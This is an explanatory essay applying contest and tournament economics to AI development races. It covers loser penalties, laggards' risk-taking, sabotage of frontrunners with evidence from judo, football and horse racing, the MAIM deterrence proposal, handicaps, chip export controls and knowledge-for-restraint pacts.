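A head start also has much less effect when losing carries a penalty. When one side is 50 ahead in a contest for a prize of 100, imposing a loss of 100 on the loser raises the leader's average effort from 12.5 to 56.25 and the laggard's from 37.5 to 93.75. The next table shows what happens as the loss grows.

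| Cost of losing | Each of two equals | Leader, 50 ahead | Laggard | Leader's cut compared with an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 56.25 | 93.75 | 44% |
| 400 | 250 | 202.5 | 247.5 | 19% |
| 900 | 500 | 451.25 | 498.75 | 10% |

In general, a given head start discourages effort less as the common stake grows. If the head start is a fraction *f* of the stake, it reduces the leader's effort by a fraction 1 − (1 − *f*)² and the laggard's by *f*². The leader in the table always saves between 37.5 and 50 units of effort, but this is small relative to its total effort when the penalty for losing is very large.

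The same thing happens in the lottery contest, where the loss of 100 raises the two teams' efforts from 22.2 and 11.1 days to 49 and 36.7. The loss also reduces the shortfall in total effort, relative to a contest between equal teams, from 33% to 14%.

A loser penalty does not reduce discouragement when the underdog's disadvantage is a higher cost of effort. An underdog whose effort costs twice as much behaves as if its stake were half the favourite's, however large the stake is. If the prize is 100, adding a loss of 100 doubles the stake and the effort of both contestants, but the underdog still stays out half the time. An AI developer that pays twice as much for compute would therefore race harder if both developers feared losing, but it would be just as discouraged relative to its rival.

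All these figures assume that contestants have the resources for the effort they want to make. A laggard that is 50 units behind and has resources for only 40 units of effort can't win an all-pay auction by steady effort, however terrible losing would be.

### When quitting is no escape

Whether a penalty for losing makes a contest fiercer depends on whether contestants can avoid it by staying out. Suppose two equal contestants compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, and a contestant that competes and loses pays a penalty of 100, while one that stays out pays nothing. Competing with no effort gains 100 if the rival stays out and loses 100 if it doesn't, so it breaks even only if the rival stays out half the time. In equilibrium, each contestant stays out half the time and otherwise picks an effort between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. Average effort is 25, compared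 with 50 if there is no penalty and 100 if the penalty also applies to contestants that stay out.

Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2010), in *Carrots and Sticks*, studied punishments in contests where each player knows only its own ability. When nobody can leave, a contest with punishments gives the same incentives as one with suitably larger rewards. When players can leave, a punishment works like an entry fee and keeps the weakest out. In an example with two players, a punishment of 16% of the prize maximizes total effort, raising it by about 8%. By their formula, a punishment of more than about a third of the prize lowers effort.

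A country that fears living under a rival's AI is in the first situation, because closing its own programme would not protect it. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied a similar problem in auctions where buyers suffer if someone else gets the item and cannot "escape to the moon" by refusing to bid. Their example is the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but both feared that other countries would buy them and gave Ukraine large payments or debt relief as it disarmed.

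Jehiel and colleagues found that when such harms are much larger than the item's value to any buyer, the seller earns most by keeping the item and collecting payments from everyone spared the harm. An AI race differs because no seller can withhold the prize. But if each side's stake is mostly the harm it would suffer from the other's victory, both would gain from an arrangement in which neither wins, provided each could check that the other was keeping to it.

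The laggard sometimes gives up even if quitting means taking the loss. In the grant example, the underdog gives up a quarter of the time and accepts the loss of its laboratory, because avoiding that loss would take too much work.

### Why the laggard gambles

Contestants often choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. In tournament theory, risk means the spread of a contestant's own results. A research team might improve a proven method, which gives predictable progress, or try a new one that could fail completely or put the team far ahead.

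Suppose the leader expects to finish 10 units ahead, and luck follows a bell curve. Each side can choose a steady method with a standard deviation of 5 or a risky one with a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the laggard's chance of winning.

| | Laggard steady | Laggard risky |
|---|---|---|
| Leader steady | 8% | 31% |
| Leader risky | 31% | 36% |

The laggard does better with the risky method whatever the leader does, and the leader does better with the steady one. Predictable results favour whoever is ahead, and a laggard is no worse off finishing 40 units behind than 10. Against a steady leader, the laggard would prefer the risky method even if it reduced the laggard's average progress by up to 19 units.

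A higher stake makes more expensive gambles worthwhile. The risky method raises the laggard's chance of winning by about 23 percentage points, which is worth about 23 when the stake is 100 and about 47 when it is 200. If the method cost an extra 40, the laggard would choose it only at the higher stake.

In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), the two sides can also quit. At every moment, each decides whether to keep paying to compete and whether to progress steadily or take a risky move. Whoever is in front when the breakthrough comes wins everything. The follower takes the risky move for as long as it competes, however poor the average return, and quits once it is too far behind. The leader progresses steadily unless the risky move has the better average return. If the return is only slightly better, the leader takes the risky move when the follower is about to quit, to push it out.

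Liu finds that the follower tolerates a larger gap when the prize is larger relative to the cost of competing, and that this gap grows without limit as the prize does. In this model, an inescapable loss has the same effect as a larger prize. If the follower could not gamble, it would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind.

Weightlifting gives unusually direct evidence of risk-taking, because athletes must announce each weight before they attempt it. A heavier weight scores more but fails more often, so it is the riskier choice. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed about 41,500 attempts at Olympic Games and world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Announced weights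 fell again below sixth place, and from about eighteenth place they were no riskier than the leader's. Only the top three win medals, so an athlete far down the ranking has little to gain even from a successful gamble.

When there are more than two contestants, those who are tied also have reason to gamble, because an average result rarely beats several rivals at once. In the model in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), when at least three funds compete, they all start at maximum risk, and only the leader then has a reason to adjust. A leader can sometimes protect itself by making the same bet as its pursuers. If two funds hold the same shares, or two developers adopt the same new method, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays.

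Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that contestants who choose both effort and risk take too much risk and make little effort, because extra effort rarely changes a result that depends mostly on luck. A race in which contestants gamble heavily may therefore seem less intense than it is if one measures only effort.

The effect of a penalty on risk-taking also depends on who bears it. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, showed that a contest organiser can curb wasteful risk by penalising last place. Suppose a contestant can either take a certain second place out of three or gamble on a 30% chance of first and a 70% chance of last. With a prize of 100 for first place only, the gamble is worth 30 on average and second place nothing, so the contestant gambles. If last place also costs 50, the gamble is worth −5 and the contestant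 plays safe. But if everyone except the winner loses 50, second place is worth −50 and the gamble still −5, so the contestant gambles again. A race whose winner dominates all the others resembles this third case.

A gamble on a new training method can fail without harming anyone else, but when a developer gambles by releasing a system without proper tests, outsiders bear part of the risk. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race, and their measured attitudes to risk did not predict those choices.

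### Three meanings of existential stakes

People who call an AI race existential may mean that the winner will destroy the loser, that the loser fears it will, or that an accident could destroy everyone. The first two increase the stake. The harm from an accident does not depend on who wins, so the risk of one can be a reason to slow down.

Fear has the same effect on effort as a real threat, since contestants act on what they expect. If a government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that losing would do it 1,000 worth of harm, its stake rises by 100, whether or not its rival intends any harm. If only the underdog in the grant example expects to lose its laboratory if defeated, its stake rises from 50 to 150 while its rival's stays at 100. The underdog becomes the favourite and works 50 days on average, against its rival's 33. Whether the threat is real still matters for policy, because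 a leader could slow both sides down by convincing its rival that losing would be bearable.

The danger of a shared accident lowers effort, whereas a loser penalty raises it. Suppose each unit of effort by either of two equal developers does 1 unit of expected damage to both, whoever wins. In the all-pay auction, as solved by Baye and colleagues in 2009, average effort for a prize of 100 then falls from 50 to 25. Each developer treats the harm it does to itself as an extra cost, but it ignores the harm it does to its rival and cannot affect the harm its rival does to it. So the shared danger slows the race by less than would be best for both. If losing also carries a penalty of 100, average effort rises back to 50.

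Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effects of the contest and the shared risk in a model of the period in which AI development speeds up. The period lasts 18 months when three labs race, and 69 months under a common rule on how much they put into research. Removing the contest while leaving the shared risk closes between 69% and more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule, with the higher figure applying when full speed is more dangerous. The contest's share falls to between 44% and 65% when averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. Gan calls the model illustrative, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that the wish to get ahead accounts for much of the danger.

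If the risk is high enough, each developer may want to stop as long as its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology side by side until each stops for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends only on the more advanced system. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither continues once another month of progress beyond a rival that has stopped would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than that month's chance of disaster.

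This rule gives some support to the idea that a large lead improves safety. In the paper's main example, the firms divide a fixed prize according to a contest formula, so a firm that already has most of it gains little from going further. If a firm with half the prize would stop when the risk reached 2% a month, a firm with 80% at the same level of technology would stop at 0.8%. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If firms are also unsure whether the rival is rational, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

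The restraint also weakens if losing looks as bad as the accident. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning if it is careful and a 75% chance if it cuts corners, which might cause an accident. Winning is worth 100 and the accident −100. If losing safely is worth 0, the developer should accept an accident risk of up to 14%. If losing is also worth −100, it should accept up to 33%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

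## Sabotage of the frontrunner

A contestant that can't accept losing can work harder, gamble, or hold its rival back. Economists call the last option sabotage, meaning effort spent on lowering a rival's output. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives examples ranging from employees who withhold information from colleagues to male bowerbirds that wreck the decorated nests of other males. Unlike someone acting out of spite, a saboteur expects to gain from the damage. A lead that discourages rivals from racing may therefore still give them a reason to attack the leader.

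### Why attackers choose the strongest rival

Suppose three contestants in a lottery contest have outputs of 4, 2 and 2, so the two weaker contestants each have a 25% chance of winning. If one of them halves the leader's output, its chance rises to 2/6, or 33%. If it halves the other weaker contestant's output instead, its chance rises only to 2/7, or 29%.

The saboteur gains more from halving the leader's output than from halving an equal's only because the first destroys two units and the second destroys one. In a lottery contest, a saboteur who could destroy exactly one unit of any rival's output would gain the same amount whichever rival they chose.

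*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains why a contestant might sabotage its strongest rival. In the paper's model, output depends partly on luck and the highest output wins. Lowering one rival's output helps a contestant only if the contestant also beats everyone else. Sabotaging the strongest rival is therefore more useful, because the contestant will probably beat a weak rival anyway, but would probably still lose to the strongest if it sabotaged the weak one.

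Sabotage can cancel the advantage of higher ability. Suppose every contestant sabotages all its rivals, each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output, and a contestant's cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount it carries out. If one rival were more likely to win than another, a third contestant could raise its own chance at no extra cost by shifting some of its sabotage from the weaker rival to the stronger. So in equilibrium everyone has the same chance of winning, whatever their abilities.

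This levelling has a limit. In Münster's worked example, one able contestant faces two weaker ones, for whom both effort and sabotage cost more. The three can have equal chances only if these costs are at most 1.6 times as high for the weaker two. Above that ratio, the weaker two direct all their sabotage at the leader, but the leader remains the favourite.

Within the limit, greater ability is a disadvantage. If effort costs the weaker two contestants 1.5 times as much, the able contestant spends 1.5 times as much as each of them for the same one-in-three chance, so the ablest may do better to stay out. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) makes different assumptions about how sabotage reduces output, but also finds that abler employees attract more attacks and may not have the best chance of promotion.

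The leader is a less attractive target when second place pays well. Hsueh found that offering several prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants, because a contestant that only needs to avoid coming last gains by sabotaging whoever is near the bottom.

### When attackers wait for each other

In the contest with outputs of 4, 2 and 2, the attack on the leader also raises the third contestant's chance from 25% to 33%, although that contestant did nothing. If the prize is worth 100, each of the two weaker contestants gains 8.3 on average from the attack. If the attack costs 10, neither will attack alone, even though together they would gain 16.7. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Konrad with this argument, which implies that sabotage should become rarer as the number of contestants grows.

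With only two contestants, nobody else shares the gain from sabotage. If their outputs are 4 and 2, halving the leader's output raises the laggard's chance of winning from 33% to 50%. With a prize of 100, that increase is worth 16.7, so the laggard will pay 10 for it. The leader also has a motive for sabotage, since halving the laggard's output would raise the leader's chance from 67% to 80%.

A race between two great powers is thus more exposed to sabotage than one among half a dozen similar companies, each of which would rather leave the attack to another. But higher stakes can make it worthwhile to attack alone. If the prize in the three-way contest were worth 200, either of the two weaker contestants would gain 16.7 by doing so. In laboratory experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players do sabotage more when the gap between winning and losing is larger.

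Players in these experiments also retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters some sabotage. But in an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo, players could retaliate against retaliation, and the damage could escalate.

### Hiding or limiting a lead

A contestant that expects rivals to attack the leader has a reason not to be seen in front. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models in which players hold back in the early rounds, and may even help their rivals or damage their own work, to avoid becoming the target later. This happens only if the rivals could still catch up. If the leader is out of reach before the last round, sabotage can't change the result.

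In an experiment with three-person contests, players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and the prospect of it reduced effort earlier. Early effort recovered when the experimenters kept interim scores secret. Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares the problem to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because a good result this year would raise what their employer demands next year.

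An AI developer that expected sabotage could slow down to avoid getting too far ahead, which would leave more time for safety work. It could instead keep its pace and conceal its results, but its rivals would then be less sure how far behind they were, and a rival that thinks it is close has more reason to race.

### Fouls in judo, football and horse racing

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most field evidence comes from sports, where referees record it. In judo, fighters are penalized for blocking an attack illegitimately, for example by bending back an opponent's finger. Until 2009 every penalty gave the opponent points, but since then the first has been only a warning. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compares 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009. Average penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, although they had been falling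 before the change. The share of fighters with two or more penalties rose from 10% to 30%, even though a second penalty still gave the opponent as many points as before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters who used up their warning early then kept fouling as the fight required.

Judo fighters also received more penalties against higher-ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters received slightly more than higher-ranked ones. This fits the theory, but judo is a weak test of whom saboteurs target because each fighter has only one opponent. Referees also penalise excessive defence, which a strong attacker forces on a weaker opponent.

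The evidence from football is mixed. Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, studied 765 matches in the top German league and found that underdogs relied more on fouls, and favourites more on successful tackles. A later study of European football, *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, found that favourites who were losing badly increased their fouling more than losing underdogs did. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that when leagues increased the reward for winning to encourage attacking play, teams attacked more but also fouled more, with no net change in scoring.

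In British handicap races, better horses carry more weight to even up the contest. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, analysed 19,635 races from 2011 and 2012. The favourite won 41% of ordinary races but only 27.5% of handicap races. Race officials found 0.46% of competitors guilty of interfering with another horse in ordinary races and 0.68% in handicap races. After adjustments for prize money, distance and other differences, the odds of interference were 1.57 times as high in handicap races. The same jockeys interfered more often in handicap races than in others, and closer races had more interference whether or not they were handicaps. Rosenberg also found more sabotage in handicap races in British data from 2019.

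Officials may simply watch handicap races more closely, as Brown and Chowdhury acknowledge. They excluded incidents that officials judged accidental, but guilty jockeys were typically punished for careless riding, so some of the "sabotage" may come from tired horses running close together. Jockeys who interfered finished 1.43 places higher than the betting odds predicted and tended to ride horses with a good chance of winning, so underdogs are not always the main saboteurs.

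Sabotage is more common in close races, probably because a small act of sabotage, like a little extra effort, matters only when the result is close. If luck follows a bell curve and one side leads by two standard deviations, a slight setback for the leader changes the result only 14% as often as it would between equals. On this evidence, a large lead should protect the leader, because it discourages sabotage as well as effort.

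But a foul sets an opponent back only briefly, while an attack on an AI project might destroy most of it. Consider a laggard in a two-way lottery contest. Destroying a tenth of its rival's output would raise its chance of winning by 2.6 percentage points if the two were level, but by only 0.9 points if the rival had ten times its output. Destroying all of the rival's output would raise its chance by 50 points in the first case and 91 points in the second. A larger lead therefore makes minor sabotage less tempting and a crippling attack more tempting.

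### Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to use this kind of threat against each other over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it and endanger its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project, for example by cyberattack, and the threat alone might deter the state from pursuing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

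A jockey or a judo fighter sabotages a rival in order to win, but a state might disable a rival's project even with no hope of winning the race, because doing so would also prevent an accident.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present MAIM as a way to stabilize threats that states would make anyway. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, respond in gradually more severe steps, and let each other verify their activities. Their main example of a red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. They also advise states against protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

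### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that the nuclear comparison fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Suppose preparing a strike has a payoff of −10, and a failed strike brings retaliation worth −1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, it is worthwhile when success is worth more than about 122. If the chance is only 10%, success must be worth more than 9,100, so a credible threat of retaliation makes waiting safe. In a race to AI as capable as people, the winner would dominate its rivals so completely that none could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), also doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on disabling a project before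 it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This answers the objection as stated, but it makes MAIM depend on acting in time.

*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the original proposal does not define its red line precisely. Abecassis also argues that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that vague red lines can work. The United States, for instance, has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But the shift from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them happens gradually inside a company, so it is harder to notice than a power cut caused by a cyberattack.

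Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's verification measures would help. Their reply defends the fuller version of MAIM, which includes inspections, but the problem remains in the minimal version, where each side relies on its own spies.

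Misjudgement could do great harm. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, have warned of attacks based on poor intelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They rely on a graduated response to keep such conflicts small. The judo results suggest that starting gently could be a problem, because a free first offence led to more offences later, but governments may not behave like fighters in a five-minute bout.

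The RAND researchers also object that a state told to halt its programme loses about as much by obeying as by being attacked. Suppose crossing the red line and succeeding is worth 100 to the leader, and the attempt uses resources worth 20. If staying below the line is worth 40, the leader is deterred once the chance that rivals would disable its project exceeds 40%. If staying below the line is worth nothing, the chance must exceed 80%. So the threat works much better if the leader can keep a valuable AI programme below the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a threat that fails to deter would slow the leader, because protecting its project would use up resources.

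Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that whoever breaks a deal on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. If cheating might go unnoticed, the penalty would have to be larger, so a gain of 60 with an even chance of detection would require a penalty above 120. A state that had already won the race might be impossible to punish, but Manheim also counts a future superintelligence as a participant, and wants the agreement to make clear to that system how to remedy the breach that created it. This would work only if the system cared about the agreement.

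### Careful, or hurried and secret

The argument that a large lead is good for safety assumes that the leader can use its lead as spare time. A threat of sabotage can take that time away. If rivals have a 5% chance of disabling the project in each month that it runs, a one-year project has a 54% chance of surviving and a six-month project has a 74% chance. If the leader considers an accident no worse than sabotage, it would gain by skipping safety tests to finish in six months instead of a year, even if this added a 25% risk of an accident.

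The threat of sabotage can also lead the frontrunner to hide its project. In the example with a prize of 100, a 50% chance of sabotage makes crossing the red line worth 30, so the leader prefers the 40 it gets by staying below. But if it can halve that chance by spending another 10 on concealment and protection, crossing is worth 45. The leader then crosses the line in secret, and outsiders can't check the project for safety.

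The threat of sabotage is more likely to make a leader careful if rivals threaten to respond to a particular dangerous practice, such as fully autonomous research, and not to the lead itself. Finishing sooner then gives no protection, but the leader can avoid sabotage by keeping people in charge of the research and letting rivals see that it does. The leader must also believe that rivals will leave it alone if it complies, even while it remains ahead.

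## Handicaps and head starts as tools of contest design

A contest organiser can hold back the strongest contestant by changing the rules, usually to get more effort out of everyone. Handicap races are one example, and golf has similar rules. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, mention a Canadian research programme that gives a head start to researchers with excellent records and more weight to proposals from junior scientists.

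### The best handicap in a lottery contest

Suppose again that the grant is worth 100 days of work to the favourite and 50 to the underdog, and that the funder counts each of the favourite's days as only *w* days. If the favourite works *x*₁ days and the underdog *x*₂, the favourite's chance of winning is

*p* = *w**x*₁/(*w**x*₁ + *x*₂).

One more day raises that chance by *w**x*₂/(*w**x*₁ + *x*₂)², and the favourite keeps working until 100 times this amount equals 1. Multiplying both sides of that condition by *x*₁ gives the favourite's effort, and the same steps give the underdog's:

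*x*₁ = 100 × *p*(1 − *p*), *x*₂ = 50 × *p*(1 − *p*).

Total effort is therefore 150 × *p*(1 − *p*), so the handicap affects it only by changing the odds. The total is highest when *p* is one half. Since the favourite always works twice as long as the underdog, the odds are even when each of the favourite's days counts as half a day. The favourite then works 25 days and the underdog 12.5, for a total of 37.5 days, compared with 33.3 without a handicap.

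A handicap can also be too strict. If each of the favourite's days counted as a quarter of a day, the underdog would win two times in three, and total effort would be back at 33.3.

### Handicaps against head starts

In the all-pay auction the same handicap doubles total effort. The favourite now has to work 100 days, the full value of the prize to it, to reach a score of 50. The underdog is also willing to go up to 50, so neither has an advantage. The favourite's effort averages 50 days and the underdog's 25, each twice what it was without the handicap. Having lost its advantage, the favourite gains nothing on average, down from 50.

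A head start for the underdog does better still. The best head start equals the difference between the two values, here 50 days. The favourite must work at least 50 days to have any chance, and in equilibrium it spreads its effort evenly between 50 and 100. The underdog behaves exactly as it would without help, staying out half the time and averaging 12.5 days overall. The favourite averages 75 days, so the total is 87.5. The favourite still wins three times out of four, so the head start makes it work more without making the contest any closer.

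An organiser who can use both handicaps and head starts does best by eliminating competition. The organiser gives the underdog a head start of 100 days, ignores any work the underdog does, and awards the prize to the favourite if the favourite matches the head start. Franke and colleagues compare this to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The favourite works 100 days and nobody else works.

The next table shows the highest total effort that each tool can achieve in the 100-against-50 example.

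| Organiser's tools | All-pay auction | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Handicap only | 75 | 37.5 |
| Head start only | 87.5 | 33.3 |
| Both | 100 | 37.5 |

Head starts fail in the lottery contest because a contestant uses them in place of its own effort. If the underdog gets a head start of 10 days, it works 1.1 days instead of 11.1. Its score is unchanged, so the favourite still works 22.2 days, and total effort falls from 33.3 to 23.3. A head start can raise total effort in a lottery contest only if the favourite values the prize at least three times as much as the underdog does. If the values are 100 and 20, total effort without help is 16.7. A head start of 25 days makes the underdog stop working but leads the favourite to work 25 days. The best handicap raises the total to 30.

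*On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) extended this result to a wide class of contests in which luck plays a part, and to organisers with aims other than total effort. In these contests, a handicap can always do at least as well as a head start.

All of this assumes that the organiser knows how much each side values the prize. When those values are private and only their distribution is known, Kirkegaard found that a head start for the weaker side still raises total effort in the all-pay auction. Handicapping the stronger side may or may not raise it, depending on how the two sides differ. An organiser with both tools should generally use both.

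### When levelling is the wrong aim

Even odds are best for total effort only when there are two contestants. Suppose a third team joins the lottery contest and also values the grant at 50. Without a handicap, the three teams work 40 days in total. The best handicap raises this to 45 and leaves the favourite with a 40% chance of winning, against 30% for each of the others. Fu and Wu show that with three or more contestants, the best rules keep every contestant's chance of winning below 50%. Under other contest rules in the class they study, favouring a stronger contestant over a weaker one can even be best for total effort.

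In the all-pay auction, an organiser may do best to exclude the favourite's closest rival. If three contestants value the prize at 100, 50 and 10, the organiser can exclude the middle contestant and give the weakest a head start of 90 over the favourite. Total effort is then 95.5, compared with 87.5 when the favourite faces the middle contestant. The weaker the opponent, the larger the head start the organiser can give it without tempting it to add enough effort to win easily.

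An organiser may also care only about the winner's effort, as a company does when it runs a race to choose its next chief executive and the losers leave. People who watch the AI frontier have a similar concern. In the 100-against-50 lottery contest, the winner's expected effort is highest when the favourite has a 58% chance of winning. To achieve this, the organiser should count each day of the favourite's work as about two thirds of a day, which offsets only part of its advantage.

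Tilting a contest can raise total effort even when there are only two contestants and they are equally matched. Fu and Wu describe a 2017 result by Drugov and Ryvkin for a lottery contest in which the organiser adds a bonus to one side's score and takes the same amount off the other's. The effect depends on how the cost of each extra unit of effort rises. Suppose the prize is worth 520 to both sides and the cost of one more unit is the square root of the effort already made, so each unit costs more than the last, but by a shrinking amount. Without a tilt, each side puts in 25.7 units. With a bonus of 15.2, the favoured side puts in 16 and the other 36, for a total of 52 instead of 51.3. The gain is tiny, and it becomes a loss if the increases in cost grow instead of shrinking.

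Handicaps and head starts on effort also require an organiser that can see effort. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that organisers usually see only noisy results. They can still adjust how those results determine prizes. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, studied two rivals who compete in several battles at once, such as firms competing on several technologies, for a prize that depends on how many each wins. To maximise effort, the organiser should require the stronger side to win at least as many battles for the full prize as the weaker side would need, and more if it is much stronger.

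Suppose the stronger side wins each of seven battles with a probability of 65%. Under simple majority, a battle decides the prize only if the stronger side wins exactly three of the other six, which happens 24% of the time. If the stronger side instead needs five wins and the weaker side only three, a battle decides the prize when the stronger side wins exactly four of the other six, which happens 33% of the time. Effort is proportional to this chance, so the handicap raises effort by 39%. It also lowers the stronger side's chance of the prize from 80% to 53%.

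Fan and colleagues prove this only for contests in which luck plays a large part in each battle. With seven battles and the least luck their proof allows, a 65% chance means that effort is about 76 times as burdensome for the weaker side as for the stronger. Simple majority remains best until the ratio reaches about 7.5, so moderate inequality doesn't justify asking more of the stronger side. If the organiser must treat both sides alike, the best rule under great inequality is to split the prize after a close result.

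### Turning the aim around

Chowdhury and colleagues call it highly questionable to maximise effort that is harmful or wasteful. A planner who wants less racing can use the same formulas to reduce effort. If the favourite's effort counted for four times as much in the lottery contest, instead of half as much, the favourite would have an 89% chance of winning and total effort would fall to 14.8 days.

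Nobody judges an AI race, so a government can't change how much each side's effort counts, but it can change how much that effort costs. Export controls on advanced chips do this to the laggard. If its progress becomes twice as expensive, the underdog in the example behaves as if the prize were worth 25 instead of 50. In the lottery contest, the underdog's progress falls from 11.1 units to 4 and the favourite's from 22.2 to 16. In the all-pay auction, the underdog's average falls from 12.5 to 3.1 and the favourite's from 25 to 12.5. In theory, then, controls slow both sides, and American controls on chip sales to China have tested that theory.

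The theory that controls on the laggard slow the race works only if the laggard is also the underdog. Suppose the laggard values winning at 200 and the leader at 100. In the all-pay auction, the laggard averages 50 units of progress and the leader 25. Controls that double the laggard's costs are meant to widen the gap, but here they make the two sides equal, and both average 50. The laggard makes as much progress as before, at twice the cost, and the leader makes twice as much.

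Controls can also make the laggard less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is close behind, the risk to everyone falls when the laggard catches up, so keeping it just behind would be dangerous.

A planner who worries more about one side dominating than about speed would instead subsidise the laggard. If a subsidy halves the laggard's costs in the original example, the two sides are equal, each makes 25 units of progress in the lottery contest, and total progress rises by half. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, describe levelling the field at no net cost to the organiser by taxing one side's prize and subsidising the other's. Taxing the favourite 25 if it wins and paying the underdog an extra 25 if it wins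 makes the prize worth 75 to both. The odds are then even, and total effort is 37.5 in the lottery contest and 75 in the all-pay auction, the same as under the best handicap.

Reducing the stakes for both sides avoids this choice between speed and dominance. Taxing the winner half the prize would halve both sides' efforts and leave the odds unchanged.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard is another kind of head start, since it gives the laggard progress it did not work for. On its own, sharing speeds up the race, so a leader that wants a calmer race needs something in return. In an all-pay auction where both sides value the prize at 100 and the leader is 50 ahead, giving away half the lead raises the leader's average effort from 12.5 to 28.1 and the laggard's from 37.5 to 46.9.

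### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leading state share some of its discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard giving up the pursuit of one powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and inspects them to check that they are not building bombs.

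In their model, two states can pay for research in every period. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Ordinary AI discoveries bring benefits as they come. The two states split the benefit of what both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what it alone knows. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

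Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap never changes. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently.

Under the pact, the leader gains because it is certain to win, and the laggard gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, since only the leader experiments and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tried. The leader does not become more careful in this model, because neither state chooses how safely to work. Stafford and Trager expect the pact to reduce the pressure to cut corners as well, but they do not model that.

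Whether both sides will accept a deal depends on the size of the gap. In one example, each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research costs 1 per period, and losing the race costs 4 per period, while winning it brings in 1. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it would lose half the benefit of a discovery by sharing it, and a rival that far behind hardly threatens it. Only a gap of exactly two allows a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

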